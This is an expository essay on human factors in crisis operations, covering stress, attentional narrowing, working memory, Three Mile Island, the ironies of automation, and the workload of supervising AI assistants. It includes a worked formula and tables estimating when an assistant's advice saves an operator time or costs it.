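Zsidó's review covers a wider range of experiments. He searched for studies that deliberately varied emotional arousal and measured visual attention, and kept 32 of 123 articles. These contained 46 experiments, averaging about 50 participants each, and most used pictures. He did not combine the effect sizes because the methods differed too much. Few of the experiments measured the breadth of attention itself.

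The effect of arousal depended mainly on whether the arousing stimulus was part of the task. When people had to find an angry face or a threatening picture, they usually found it faster the more arousing it was. They also tended to look at arousing pictures for longer. Irrelevant arousing pictures shown during a task usually made performance worse. In one experiment, 126 people solved simple sums more slowly while arousing pictures were in view, though they made no more mistakes. When the arousing picture or sound came before the task, some studies found faster searching and others found no change.

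These results do not fit a simple law in which arousal removes irrelevant information, because the pictures beside the sums were irrelevant and the most arousing ones were the most distracting. Task difficulty may also matter. In one experiment in the review, by Schupp and colleagues, arousing pictures interfered with an easy counting task but not with a hard one. The experiment had only 16 participants, but it shows how a demanding task could block out other information even without stress.

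Davis, Hogan and Hart (2024), in *Myths of trauma memory*, criticize a stronger version of the narrowing hypothesis that expert witnesses for the prosecution have presented in sexual assault trials. According to these experts, stress focuses victims' attention on the central details of an assault, which victims then remember accurately. Davis, Hogan and Hart accept that considerable evidence links emotion with narrowed attention. They object that it is hard to predict what attention will narrow to, and that people can misinterpret what they attend to. For example, witnesses to an armed crime often look at the weapon and remember the criminal's face poorly, and disgust can turn attention away from its cause.

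A designer who knows that an operator's attention has narrowed still does not know which display the operator is watching. Much of the evidence in the courtroom debate also comes from memory, and people can forget details they noticed at the time.

Davis, Hogan and Hart also mention that researchers may have cause and effect the wrong way round. A horrifying sight can frighten people and attract their attention at the same time, so the sight, rather than the fear, may narrow their attention. Similarly, an engine-fire warning might hold a pilot's attention because it is loud, urgent and important, and even a pilot who felt no fear might neglect the altimeter.

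### Real threats

The 2025 study tested responses to pictures of desserts and rocks rather than to an emergency, and participants did not find the pictures very exciting. On a scale from 0 to 4 for the strength of the urge to approach or avoid, desserts averaged 2.27 and rocks 1.75. Goodhew and colleagues concede that stronger emotions might have an effect that the ones they studied did not. Fear might also affect attention differently than appetite does.

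Sørensen and Barratt (2014), in *Is threat the only modulator of attentional selectivity?*, discuss an experiment by van Steenbergen and colleagues in which pleasant and unpleasant pictures both widened people's pupils, a sign of arousal, but only unpleasant ones made their attention more selective. Van Steenbergen and colleagues concluded that arousal alone is not enough to make attention more selective. Sørensen and Barratt disagree, because people in their own laboratory became better at separating targets from distractors when the timing of a display put them on alert, without any emotional pictures. They think that arousal narrows attention in general and that a threat also attracts attention to itself.

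Experimenters can create a more immediate threat by warning participants that they may receive an electric shock. *The impact of anxiety upon cognition* reviews such experiments, including several that used the Stroop task, in which people have to ignore a distracting word. If anxiety removes irrelevant cues, the threat of a shock should make the word easier to ignore. Some studies found that it did, some found the opposite and some found no effect. In one experiment, participants had to say whether a picture showed a house or a building while ignoring a word printed across it. They did worse under threat when the word contradicted the picture, but a second study by the same research group did not confirm this.

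Studies of acute stress conflict in a similar way. *Acute stress is associated with increased auditory distraction* cites some in which stress made people more selective and others in which it made them more distractible. Thomas and Wulff, in *What the Acute Stress Response Suggests about Memory*, conclude that acute stress increases processing of high-priority features and reduces processing of extraneous ones, which is close to Mather and Sutherland's view. Differences in priority could explain the conflict, since a distracting word might have high priority in one experiment and low priority in another. But this explanation, like Easterbrook's hypothesis, can fit almost any result if researchers decide what had priority after they have seen the result.

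Pictures of real disasters do not necessarily capture attention. *Crisis-related stimuli do not increase the emotional attentional blink* reports that images related to Hurricane Harvey and the COVID-19 pandemic did not take priority over what students were trying to do. However, the students only saw reminders of a crisis and did not have to manage one.

Shock experiments involve a real threat but only a simple task. A flight simulator offers a realistic task, but a simulated emergency adds work as well as stress. After an engine failure, the pilot must also complete a checklist, make a radio call and perhaps choose a new airport. If the pilot then misses a loss of altitude, the cause could be fear, the extra work or both. To separate them, experimenters would have to vary the threat while keeping the tasks and displays the same.

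### Tunneling without a stress effect

The first premise of the argument about assistants is that attention fixes on too few things in a crisis. This is plausible even if the direct effect of stress is weak or varies between people and tasks, because a crisis also gives operators faults to diagnose, several tasks to do at once and alarms that compete for their attention. These can produce tunneling in people who are not afraid. In the workload ratio D / C, demand can rise sharply even if capacity stays the same. Stress might even help some operators by strengthening their attention to the readings they were trained to check.

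The choice of remedy depends on what causes attention to narrow. If fear is the main cause, teaching operators to stay calm should protect them, and a calm crew could cope with an assistant that produces a lot of text. If the work and the displays are the main cause, the same text could contribute to tunneling even in a calm crew.

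## How much working memory holds, and what stress does to it

An operator who has checked every relevant gauge still has to remember the readings long enough to compare them. The second premise of the argument about assistants is that working memory can hold only a little information at once, and that stress may reduce this capacity.

In 1974 the psychologists Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch proposed the standard description of working memory, which divides it into three parts. A phonological loop holds words and numbers as sounds, which fade within a couple of seconds unless the person silently repeats them. A visuospatial sketchpad holds shapes and positions. A central executive directs attention and works on whatever the other two hold, for example by subtracting one altitude from another. In 2000 Baddeley added an episodic buffer, which combines sounds, images and knowledge from long-term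 memory into a single scene.

Suppose a controller tells a pilot to descend to 5,000 feet and turn left to a heading of 240 degrees. The pilot repeats the numbers in the loop, pictures the turn on the sketchpad and uses the executive to check the new altitude against the terrain. If an assistant displays a sentence of advice at that moment, reading it also uses the loop, because people tend to say words silently to themselves as they read. The pilot may have forgotten the heading by the end of the sentence.

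### Seven items or four chunks

In *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956), George Miller noted that adults can usually repeat about seven digits, letters or words after hearing them once. He argued that the limit applies to chunks. A chunk is a group of items that a person already knows as a unit, so that remembering one part brings back the rest. Someone who reads the digits 1, 7, 8, 9, 1, 9, 4, 5 as the years 1789 and 1945 has two items to remember instead of eight. Miller described a man who learned to translate strings of zeros and ones into larger numbers, such as 101 into 5, and could then repeat about 40 binary digits.

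Seven items is probably too high an estimate of working memory for anyone who is busy. People remembering a phone number rehearse it and group the digits, which makes their memory look larger than it is. In 2001 Nelson Cowan reviewed experiments that prevented both and put the capacity at about four chunks, with most adults between three and five. Experiments with simple shapes give a similar figure, three or four objects. Some researchers reject a fixed number and think people spread a limited resource over everything they try to remember, so each extra item makes their memory of the others less precise. On that view, an operator with five pressures in mind would remember all five imprecisely instead of forgetting one, which can be just as bad when a reading is close to its limit.

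Much of experts' seemingly superior memory comes from grouping items into chunks. In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon showed chess players a position for five seconds and then asked them to rebuild it. A master put about 16 pieces back correctly and a beginner about four. When the experimenters placed the pieces at random, the master lost almost all of this advantage.

### What an interruption costs

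Erik Altmann and Gregory Trafton propose that memory for an unfinished goal fades while a person attends to something else, and that it takes a cue to bring it back. In 2014, with David Hambrick, they tested very short interruptions. Participants worked through a fixed sequence of steps, each with its own rule, and occasionally had to stop to type a few letters. Interruptions averaging 4.4 seconds tripled the rate at which participants then did the wrong step, and those averaging 2.8 seconds doubled it. Participants made no more mistakes than usual in carrying out the steps themselves, so the interruptions seem to have made them lose their place in the sequence rather than their concentration.

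An operator diagnosing a fault can lose their place in the same way. Someone who has ruled out two causes of falling pressure usually has no display that records this. After answering an alarm, they may check the same two causes again or wrongly assume they have checked a third.

Interruptions also threaten prospective memory, the ability to remember to do something later. Rahul Dodhia and Key Dismukes pointed out in 2009 that every interruption creates a prospective memory task, because the person has to remember to return to what they were doing. In their experiments, people answering blocks of questions often started a new block after an interruption and forgot to finish the old one. They returned to it more often if they had a few seconds to prepare before the interruption or got a reminder when it ended.

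Liang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of acute stress on working memory in pilots*, blame a 1996 mid-air collision near Delhi on stress, which they say impaired the pilots' memory and made them forget to stop descending at the altitude the controller had assigned. This explanation is hard to confirm. Everyone on both aircraft died, so nobody could ask the pilots what they remembered, and a crew that had misheard the altitude could have flown the same path.

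### Three Mile Island

The accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, illustrates how much operators may have to keep in mind. The facts below come from the 1979 report by a presidential commission chaired by the mathematician John Kemeny.

Just after four in the morning on March 28, 1979, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators of Three Mile Island's second reactor stopped. The turbine and then the reactor shut down automatically, as designed. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system had risen, and a relief valve had opened to reduce it. The valve should have closed within seconds, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. A light in the control room went out when the valve lost the electric power that had opened it, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed.

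Emergency pumps started, but two closed valves kept their water from reaching the steam generators, and eight minutes passed before anyone noticed. Meanwhile, the pressure in the cooling system fell, but the water level rose in the pressurizer, the tank that regulates this pressure. The operators had learned in training not to let the tank fill completely, so when injection pumps started automatically to replace lost cooling water, the operators shut one down and cut back the other.

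More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. The printer that logged the alarms fell more than two and a half hours behind. Some of the instruments that could have revealed the leak were on the back of the control panel, so anyone who went to look at them had to remember the readings on the front.

The table lists nine facts an operator would have needed to work out what was wrong about five minutes into the accident. The list is a reconstruction from the commission's account, and someone else might count a little differently. The second column shows how an expert who recognizes each fault would group the facts.

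| Fact | Expert's chunk |
|---|---|
| The main feedwater pumps have stopped | Shutdown after a loss of feedwater |
| The turbine has shut down | Shutdown after a loss of feedwater |
| The reactor has shut down | Shutdown after a loss of feedwater |
| The emergency feedwater pumps are running | Blocked emergency feedwater |
| The steam generators have little water | Blocked emergency feedwater |
| Pressure in the cooling system is low | Leak through the relief valve |
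| The pressurizer's water level is rising | Leak through the relief valve |
| The relief valve opened, and its light is now out | Leak through the relief valve |
| The injection pumps started by themselves, and the crew has cut them back | Leak through the relief valve |

Without chunking, nine facts are more than twice what four slots can hold. The expert groups them into three chunks and has a slot left for something else, such as what to do next. At this point the actual crew had recognized only the shutdown, so they had seven items to hold, one chunk and six separate facts.

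These numbers overstate the burden in some ways. Four people were on duty, and most of the facts stayed visible on the panel, so nobody had to memorize all nine. But one person still had to consider the facts of the leak together to see that they had a single cause. Overload may also not have been decisive. The crew had been trained to treat a rising level as a sign of too much water, so even an operator with unlimited memory could have made the same mistake.

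### Thirty-four experiments on stress

Stress could make this worse by reducing the number of chunks a person can hold. Shields, Sazma and Yonelinas (2016), in *The effects of acute stress on core executive functions*, pooled experiments in which researchers put people under stress, for example with ice water or a speech before a stern panel, and compared their performance with that of people in a calmer condition. Of the 51 studies they collected, 34 tested working memory, in a total of 1,353 participants.

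Stress lowered working memory scores by 0.197 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.064 to 0.330). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person under stress did about as well as someone at the 42nd percentile of the unstressed group.

Stress impaired working memory mainly in demanding tasks. Many of the experiments used the n-back task, in which people see or hear a series of items and say whether each one matches the item n places earlier. In a 2-back task, the last digit of 4, 7, 4 is a match. Shields and colleagues counted 3-back and harder versions as high load, along with tests that push people to the limit of what they can remember. Stress lowered scores by 0.303 standard deviations under high load and by 0.049 otherwise, and the smaller effect could be due to chance.

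The stressors ranged from stressful videos to a mock prisoner-of-war experience, and more severe ones impaired working memory more. Drops were also larger when more time passed between the start of the stress and the test, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Studies with a higher proportion of men found larger drops too, probably because the most carefully controlled studies often recruited only men. Careful control was one of the best predictors of a large drop, and for well-controlled studies with a high memory load the estimated drop was 0.519 standard deviations. The rise in cortisol, a stress hormone, did not predict the size of the drop.

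The effect appears to vary more than Shields and colleagues imply when they call it relatively consistent across conditions. They estimate the variance between studies at 0.11, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.33, larger than the average effect. If the true effects follow a bell curve, stress would improve working memory in more than a quarter of settings. The researchers also excluded experiments in which people did two tasks at once, because such tasks draw on more than one mental ability. This makes sense for isolating memory, but operators in a crisis usually have at least two tasks.

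### Which tasks measure memory

Dang (2017), *The effects of acute stress on core executive functions*, a commentary that takes its title from the meta-analysis, objects to how Shields and colleagues classified the tasks. Most of the dispute is about inhibition, the ability to resist distractions and habitual responses, but part of it concerns memory. Shields and colleagues had counted the forward span task, in which people repeat a series of items in the order they received them, as a test of inhibition. When Dang pooled the five studies that used this task, stress lowered scores by only 0.06 standard deviations, with an interval from a drop of 0.28 to a gain of 0.17. Dang suggests that stress may make it harder to manipulate information in memory but not to store it. If so, a stressed pilot could repeat a heading correctly but have trouble working out the opposite one.

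Shields (2017), in *Response*, answers that simple storage is not an executive function and that forward span depends mainly on not being distracted. He agrees that the effect of stress on inhibition is unsettled. Whether storage counts as an executive function matters less to operators than whether stress impairs it, and five studies are too few to rule out impairment. Dang's interval includes the drop of 0.197 that Shields and colleagues found for working memory. One of the five was a field experiment with Special Forces candidates, whose scores fell by 0.70, although that study's interval just includes zero.

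*Acute Exposure to the Cold Pressor Stress Impairs Working Memory Functions* (Xin, Gu and colleagues, 2020) tested storage more directly. Twenty-four women aged 18 to 23 held their feet in ice water for five minutes on one day and in warm water on another. After each soak, they saw two or four red bars for 0.1 seconds and, 0.9 seconds later, had to say whether one had turned.

The researchers calculated how many bars each woman remembered. Suppose she remembers K of N bars. When a bar turns, she notices if it is one of those K, which has a probability of K / N. Otherwise she guesses, and she reports a change as often as she does when nothing has changed. With H for the share of real changes she reports and F for the share of false reports, H = K / N + (1 − K / N) × F. Solving for K gives:

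K = N × (H − F) / (1 − F)

For example, a woman who sees four bars, notices 70% of the changes, and reports a change in 10% of the trials without one remembers 4 × (0.7 − 0.1) / (1 − 0.1), or about 2.7 bars.

The women remembered an average of 2.70 out of four bars after warm water and 2.53 after ice water. The average did not change significantly when there were only two bars. When two red bars appeared beside two green ones that the women had to ignore, they remembered 1.53 red bars after ice water instead of 1.61, and their accuracy fell from 90% to 86%. They were also 60 to 70 milliseconds slower after ice water in every condition. The study was small and included only women of one age group, but it suggests that stress can reduce storage when memory is nearly full or when there is something to ignore, as there is in an alarm flood.

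### During stress and after it

Roos, Knight and colleagues (2017), in *Conceptual precision is key in acute stress research*, criticized the meta-analysis on broader grounds. Shields and Yonelinas (2018), in *Balancing precision with inclusivity in meta-analyses*, summarize and respond to the criticisms, one of which is that the pooled tasks differ too much from each other. They accept that an average over many tasks cannot predict the result of any particular one, but maintain that it shows an effect on the ability the tasks share.

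Roos and colleagues also questioned the use of studies that had not confirmed a stress response by measuring cortisol. Shields and Yonelinas reply that stress does not always raise cortisol, and that studies with and without this confirmation gave similar results for working memory. They also ran a new analysis to address the complaint that stressors of different lengths make timings hard to compare. Longer delays still went with larger drops in working memory after they allowed for the type of stressor and the time since it had ended.

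The meta-analysis could not test whether stress has a different effect while it lasts than it does afterwards, because there were too few studies. This gap is serious because operators have to think during the emergency. The pooled figure comes mostly from people who had just finished a speech or taken a limb out of cold water. Harsher stressors did more harm, so the figure may understate the effect of real danger, but these experiments don't show by how much.

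### Stressed pilots who did slightly better

The pilots in Liang and colleagues' experiment are more like operators than most volunteers, and their results differ from the average. The 42 men were 21 to 25 years old and had flown a little over 230 hours on average, partly in simulators. Half answered aviation questions on video while a psychologist and a flight instructor in uniform frowned at them and recorded scores. They then repeatedly subtracted 18, starting from 2,031. The other half read about civil aviation and did easy sums. All 42 then spent half an hour on 0-back, 1-back and 2-back tasks.

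The stressed pilots answered 95% of the 1-back items correctly, compared with 92% for the others, although Liang and colleagues had predicted that stress would impair memory. The two groups did not differ significantly on the 0-back or 2-back task.

A gap of three percentage points is about five answers in 180. The gap was statistically significant (p = 0.03), but it was not significant (p = 0.075) on a measure that separates good memory from a preference for one of the two keys. The pilots also took the tests after the stressor. Their average anxiety score rose from 33 at rest to 46 after the interview, then fell to 35 by the end of the memory tasks. Their hearts still beat 85 times a minute during the tasks, compared with 79 at rest, and their cortisol was still raised. The experiment therefore tested pilots who were physically aroused but probably no longer very anxious.

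The experiment with pilots also conflicts less with the meta-analysis than it seems to. Even the 2-back task falls below what Shields and colleagues class as high load, and at lower loads they found almost no effect. They calculate that an experiment needs 57 people in each group to reliably detect the largest drop they estimated, and this one had 21. The lack of a difference on the 2-back task is therefore weak evidence that pilots' memory withstands stress.

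Older adults may also be an exception. Mikneviciute, Ballhausen and colleagues (2022), in *Does older adults' cognition particularly suffer from stress?*, pooled five studies of people with an average age of at least 60 and found that working memory improved by 0.16 standard deviations under stress. They call this an enhancement, but their adjusted interval runs from −0.01 to 0.33, so there may be no effect. Even so, the result makes it risky to apply findings from students to a control room with older staff.

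### Experts and unfamiliar failures

Memory researchers use digits and coloured bars because hardly anyone has expertise in them. Operators are experts on their own plant or aircraft, which is the best objection to the second premise. In the 1980s, Gary Klein and colleagues interviewed 26 experienced fire commanders about 156 decisions they had made at fires. The commanders seldom compared options. Usually they recognized a familiar type of situation and so knew what to watch for, what should happen next and what action would normally work. If they had time, they imagined carrying out the action and looked for problems before giving the order.

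Klein called this recognition-primed decision making. It needs little working memory, because the commander holds one situation and one plan in mind instead of a list of alternatives. Practised procedures and checklists reduce the load further. Anders Ericsson and Walter Kintsch argued in 1995 that experts can also store the details of a familiar task in long-term memory and retrieve them when needed, which would protect them from interruptions. Klein's evidence comes from interviews after the event, so the commanders may have forgotten options they dismissed quickly. Still, an experienced commander seems unlikely to handle a house fire as a list of separate facts.

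Recognition is less useful when the failure is unfamiliar, and it can mislead. The crew at Three Mile Island recognized a rising level in the pressurizer, which their training had taught them to see as too much water. But with a leak at the top of the pressurizer, the level could rise while the system lost water. The falling pressure did not fit their explanation, and in Klein's model a violated expectation is a reason to think again. Thinking again requires working with separate facts, which is when the limit of about four chunks matters most.

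The commission also found that the same type of valve had stuck open in 1977 at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio with a reactor from the same manufacturer. The operators there had also cut back the injection pumps as the level rose. An engineer at the manufacturer warned of the danger in a memo more than a year before the accident at Three Mile Island, but the warning never reached that plant's operators. Better training could have made this failure familiar to them, but it cannot do the same for failures that nobody has foreseen.

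The second premise therefore holds mainly for unfamiliar problems, where operators cannot rely on chunks they already have. Its claim about stress has modest support. Stress reduces working memory a little on average and more when the load is high, but hardly anyone has measured this during an emergency.

The argument about assistants does not depend much on the effect of stress. In the experiment by Xin and colleagues, the women held about a sixth of a bar less in working memory under stress. A message from an assistant that an operator has to remember while checking a gauge adds a whole chunk, unless it fits with something the operator already has in mind. An assistant can also reduce the number of chunks an operator has to hold. If one at Three Mile Island had reported that the relief valve was probably stuck open, that one explanation could have replaced four separate facts, provided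 the operators believed it.

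## How supervising an assistant creates work

To benefit from an assistant's warning about the stuck valve, the operators at Three Mile Island would have had to notice it among the alarms, read it, and decide whether to believe it or the light on their panel. The third premise of the argument about assistants is that this work uses the same attention and memory that operators need to handle the emergency.

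### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating a plant can make its operators' problems worse instead of removing them. Her paper deals mainly with process industries, with some examples from the flight deck.

A designer who thinks operators are unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves them the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. Nobody chose these tasks because they suit people or fit together. They are usually monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

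Monitoring is hard because even a motivated person can watch a display for only about half an hour if very little happens on it. An alarm can do the watching, but then someone has to notice when the alarm breaks. Even better alarms would not let the operator check the computer's decisions as it makes them, because the owners installed it to decide faster than a person and take more factors into account. The operator can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable. If the owners installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, that judgement is a poor test of its decisions. Bainbridge concluded that the monitor "has been given an impossible task".

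Taking over from automation requires manual skill, knowledge of the plant and an up-to-date picture of its state, and all of these suffer while the automation is in control. An operator who has not adjusted a process by hand for months tends to overshoot, and then cannot tell whether the swings come from the fault or from the corrections. Operators also find it hard to recall knowledge they rarely use. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to take over at once must make decisions without that feel for the process.

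An operator usually has to take over when something has gone wrong with the process. Ordinary actions will not be enough then, so the operator ought to be more skilled and less busy than average. But automation has made the operator less skilled, and controlling the process clumsily adds further work.

Bainbridge warned that automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it until the trend can no longer be corrected. An accident two years after the paper fits this description. In February 1985, one of the four engines on a China Airlines Boeing 747 lost power over the Pacific. The autopilot kept the wings level, applying more and more correction as the aircraft slowed. When the captain disconnected it, the aircraft rolled over and fell about 30,000 feet before he regained control.

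Her argument applies best to automation that runs a system for long periods and then hands all of it back. A program that ranks alerts for an analyst who works on them all day should damage the analyst's skills less. Her point about monitoring applies better to such a program, since no analyst can repeat a ranking of thousands of log entries in the time available. But some answers are much easier to check than to find. The operators at Three Mile Island could have checked for a stuck valve by looking at the temperature in the pipe behind it. Even that check might have failed, because the valve had been leaking for some time and they were used to high readings there.

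Other writers have applied the paper to newer technology. *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?* (Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues, 2012) used case studies from three fields to identify where the ironies persisted. A blog essay, *AI and the ironies of automation*, applies them to office work in which AI agents do the job while a person watches and steps in if something goes wrong. The comparison is reasonable, but the essay relies on analogy and offers no measurements.

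### The effort of watching

In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer step around a blank clock face for two hours and report the occasional double step. They missed about one in six during the first half-hour and about one in four after that. Many psychologists attributed the increase in misses to boredom because they assumed the task demanded very little.

Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews (2008) reviewed the evidence against that assumption. People rate the workload of such tasks as high, and higher still when the task requires more processing. Blood flow in the brain, measured by ultrasound, changes as detection declines. People also become less engaged and more distressed, especially when the task is difficult. Grier et al. (2003) likewise say that the workload findings are more consistent with a decline in people's resources for processing information than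 with a fall in arousal.

The boredom account still has supporters. Helton and Russell (2015) describe attempts to find a compromise between explanations based on too little stimulation and those based on too much demand. The choice matters when designing a watch rota, because a tired operator needs a break, while a bored one might do better with an extra task. On either account, an operator who has been watching for an hour will probably miss more than someone who has just started.

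These experiments studied rare signals, and signals are plentiful in a crisis, so the findings apply mostly to the hours beforehand. An operator who has supervised a reliable assistant through a quiet night may already be worn out when the emergency starts. During the emergency, monitoring the assistant mainly means glancing at its panel to check for anything new, and each glance takes the operator's eyes off something else.

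### Reading, checking, instructing and repairing

An operator who supervises an assistant has to check and correct its recommendations as well as monitor it. For example, an ambulance dispatcher whose assistant recommends which vehicle to send has to glance at its panel and read each new recommendation. She then checks that the vehicle is where the assistant places it and that its crew has the right training. If she knows that a bridge on the route has closed, she has to tell the assistant. If she learns this only after the ambulance has set off, she has to send another vehicle and redirect the first.

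Supervising an assistant involves several tasks, which take time for different reasons. Monitoring takes time even when the assistant has nothing to report. Reading takes longer when messages are longer or more frequent. Checking takes longer when the problem is unfamiliar. An experienced dispatcher can recognize a sensible route in her own district at a glance but has to look up one elsewhere. Instructing takes more work when events differ from what the assistant has on record, as they often do in a crisis. Operators rarely have to recover from a mistake, but doing so can take longer than all the other tasks combined.

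Earl Wiener, who studied airline cockpits for NASA, coined the term "clumsy automation" largely because of the effort it takes to instruct automation. For a report published in 1989, he followed crews at two American airlines who flew the Boeing 757, then a highly automated aircraft. The pilots liked the aircraft but had mixed feelings about how the automation affected their workload. The flight computer navigated almost unaided during a long cruise, when the pilots had little else to do. But if a controller changed the runway shortly before landing, a pilot had to look down and type in a new approach while the crew also had to descend, slow the aircraft, run checklists and look out for other traffic.

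People also have to find information before they can read it. In *Investigating Cognitive Load in Energy Network Control Rooms*, Afzal, Prouzeau and colleagues (2022) measured heart activity and eye movements in the operators who manage Australia's electricity market, each of whom works with seven screens. Unexpected events raised the operators' load, both because the events were difficult and because the computer systems made them harder to handle. Operators, who had arranged their programs to suit normal days, had to search for the right procedure in folders of hundreds of Word documents and look back and forth between distant screens. They also had to keep telling each other what they were doing, because the system did not display it.

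More detail does not necessarily make a message quicker to deal with. Afzal and colleagues cite research on alarm handling in which both too much and too little information slowed diagnosis, and episodes with a lot of information took longer than those with little. Those episodes may have taken longer partly because complicated faults produce more information. Even so, a designer cannot assume that a longer explanation is worth the time it takes to read.

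### Text, speech and simple signals

How much a message burdens the operator also depends on what the operator is doing when it arrives. Wickens's multiple resource theory, which divides a person's mental resources into partly separate pools, predicts that two tasks interfere more when they draw on the same pools. As Afzal and colleagues summarize it, the theory distinguishes perceiving and thinking from responding, seeing from hearing, spatial information from words, and manual responses from spoken ones.

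A pilot flying by hand on instruments uses the eyes, spatial judgement and the hands. Written advice also needs the eyes, and the pilot can't read a sentence while looking at an altimeter. Spoken advice leaves the eyes free. So does a tone with one fixed meaning, which also has no words to process. Afzal and colleagues cite a driving simulator study by Parkes and Coleman in which route guidance worked best when drivers heard it instead of reading it.

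The ranking changes with the task. The table applies the theory to two situations, and its entries are predictions, not measurements.

| Form of message | While watching instruments | While listening to a controller |
|---|---|---|
| Text | High conflict, because both need the eyes | Some conflict, because both involve words |
| Speech | Low conflict | High conflict, because both need the ears and involve words |
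| Simple tone | Low conflict | Some conflict, because both need the ears |

Speech and tones also have drawbacks. People absorbed in a demanding task can miss them, as the crew of Flight 401 may have missed the altitude chime. A listener has to remember a spoken sentence, whereas text stays on the screen. A tone can convey only what the operator has already learned it means.

In all these forms, judging whether the advice is right also draws on the operator's resources for thinking. Reading a recommendation aloud spares the operator from having to look at it, but doesn't make a doubtful recommendation easier to judge. The theory therefore supports short spoken warnings about things that need immediate action more strongly than it supports assistants that talk at length.

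### Adding up the savings and the costs

An assistant saves work only when the operator uses its advice, but the operator has to read all of it to find out what is useful. One way to add this up is to count seconds of the operator's time in each minute:

net saving = n × (u × s − r − v − q × c) − m − i

The assistant sends n messages per minute, and the operator uses a share u of them. Each used message saves an amount of work s. Reading a message takes r seconds and checking it takes v seconds. A share q of the messages leads to a mistake, which takes c seconds to repair. Each minute, the operator also spends m seconds monitoring the assistant and i seconds instructing it. All the numbers below are invented.

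| Quantity | Quiet minute | Crisis minute |
|---|---|---|
| Messages (n) | 1 | 4 |
| Share used (u) | 90% | 40% |
| Saving per used message (s) | 20 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Reading (r) | 3 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Checking (v) | 4 seconds | 6 seconds |
| Share causing a mistake (q) | 1% | 2% |
| Repair (c) | 60 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Monitoring (m) | 2 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Instructing (i) | 2 seconds | 6 seconds |
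| Net saving | 6.4 seconds | −16.8 seconds |

In the quiet minute, the assistant's one message saves the operator an average of 18 seconds and takes 7.6 seconds to read, check and sometimes repair. Monitoring and instructing the assistant take another 4 seconds, which leaves a saving of 6.4 seconds. In the crisis minute, each of the four messages saves an average of 8 seconds but takes 10.2 seconds to handle, so together they lose the operator 8.8 seconds. Monitoring and instructing take another 8 seconds, which brings the total loss to 16.8 seconds.

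Suppose that without the assistant, the operator has 20 seconds of work in the quiet minute and 55 in the crisis minute. With the assistant, the work falls to 13.6 seconds in the quiet minute but rises to 71.8 in the crisis minute, more than the operator can finish in that time. The assistant reduces work when the operator has time to spare and adds it when time is short, a pattern Wiener called clumsy.

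The obvious response for an operator in this position is to stop checking. That frees 24 seconds in the crisis minute and turns the loss into a gain of 7.2 seconds. If it also raises the share of messages that cause a mistake from 2% to 12%, the extra repairs take 24 seconds on average and cancel the time saved. But the repairs come later, so skipping the checks can seem to work for a while.

The assistant can also save the operator time overall in a crisis. With the other crisis numbers unchanged, it breaks even if each message the operator uses saves 30.5 seconds instead of 20. If each saves a full minute, the operator gains 47.2 seconds. Advice may well save more time in a crisis, when a correct diagnosis can spare the operator a long search. The fourth premise therefore depends on whether the time saved by good advice rises faster than the time spent dealing with all the advice.

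In an early study by Ephrath that Bainbridge describes, operators performed worse with computer advice because they made the decisions themselves anyway and checking the computer added to their work. In the formula, u was close to zero while the added work remained. In another early experiment, Sinaiko found that people let a computer do most of the assigning when loads were light, but overrode it much more often when loads were heavy. If that is typical, operators give up much of the saving in work when they most need it.

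Bainbridge also cites a study by Ephrath and Young that supports assistance under load. People controlled a single process better by hand, but they did better with an autopilot in the complex setting of a cockpit simulator. Johannsen and Rouse found that pilots with an autopilot reported planning in more depth during emergencies involving the aircraft itself, apparently because they did not have to fly at the same time. The pilots reported less planning in abnormal environmental conditions, presumably because the autopilot was already handling those conditions.

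An autopilot takes over a task, so the pilot does not have to both perform and check it. Ephrath's computer gave advice on decisions that the operators still made themselves. This difference may explain why the autopilot helped under load and the computer did not, although Bainbridge reports the studies too briefly to be sure.

People can also misjudge whether an assistant saves them time. In 2025 the research organization METR ran a randomized trial in which 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks on software they knew well, with AI tools allowed on some tasks and forbidden on others. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, and spent part of that time writing instructions, waiting for the output and reviewing it. Afterwards they still believed that the tools had made them about 20% faster. The tools dated from early 2025 and have improved a great deal since, so the slowdown may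 no longer hold. The trial also didn't test life-threatening situations. But it suggests that an operator's belief that an assistant saved time is weak evidence that it did.

### Supervising several machines

An operator with several assistants has to divide supervision among them. In the early 2000s Dan Olsen, Michael Goodrich and other robotics researchers proposed a simple estimate of how many machines one person can handle, called fan-out. It uses the neglect time, which is how long a machine can run before its performance becomes unacceptable, and the interaction time, which is how long the operator needs to set it right again:

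fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

The formula follows from one full cycle of flight and attention. A drone that flies unattended for 10 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of attention has a 12-minute cycle. Because each drone occupies the operator for 2 of those 12 minutes, the operator has time for six, attending to one while the other five fly by themselves.

This estimate is too high, because machines have to wait. The operator may be busy with another machine, may need time to remember what this one was doing, or may not have noticed that it needs help. Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell added waiting time to the formula in 2008:

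fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

In a simulation of unmanned aircraft, the time aircraft spent waiting for an operator cut the predicted number of aircraft per operator by up to 67%. Most of this waiting occurred because operators had lost awareness of the situation and did not realize that an aircraft needed attention.

Fan-out falls when each machine needs attention sooner, and a crisis can also make each interaction longer. The times in this example are invented.

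| Situation | Neglect time | Interaction time | Waiting time | Fan-out without waiting | Fan-out with waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 10 minutes | 2 minutes | 1 minute | 6 | 4.3 |
| Machines need help sooner | 4 minutes | 2 minutes | 2 minutes | 3 | 2 |
| Each interaction also takes longer | 4 minutes | 4 minutes | 4 minutes | 2 | 1.5 |

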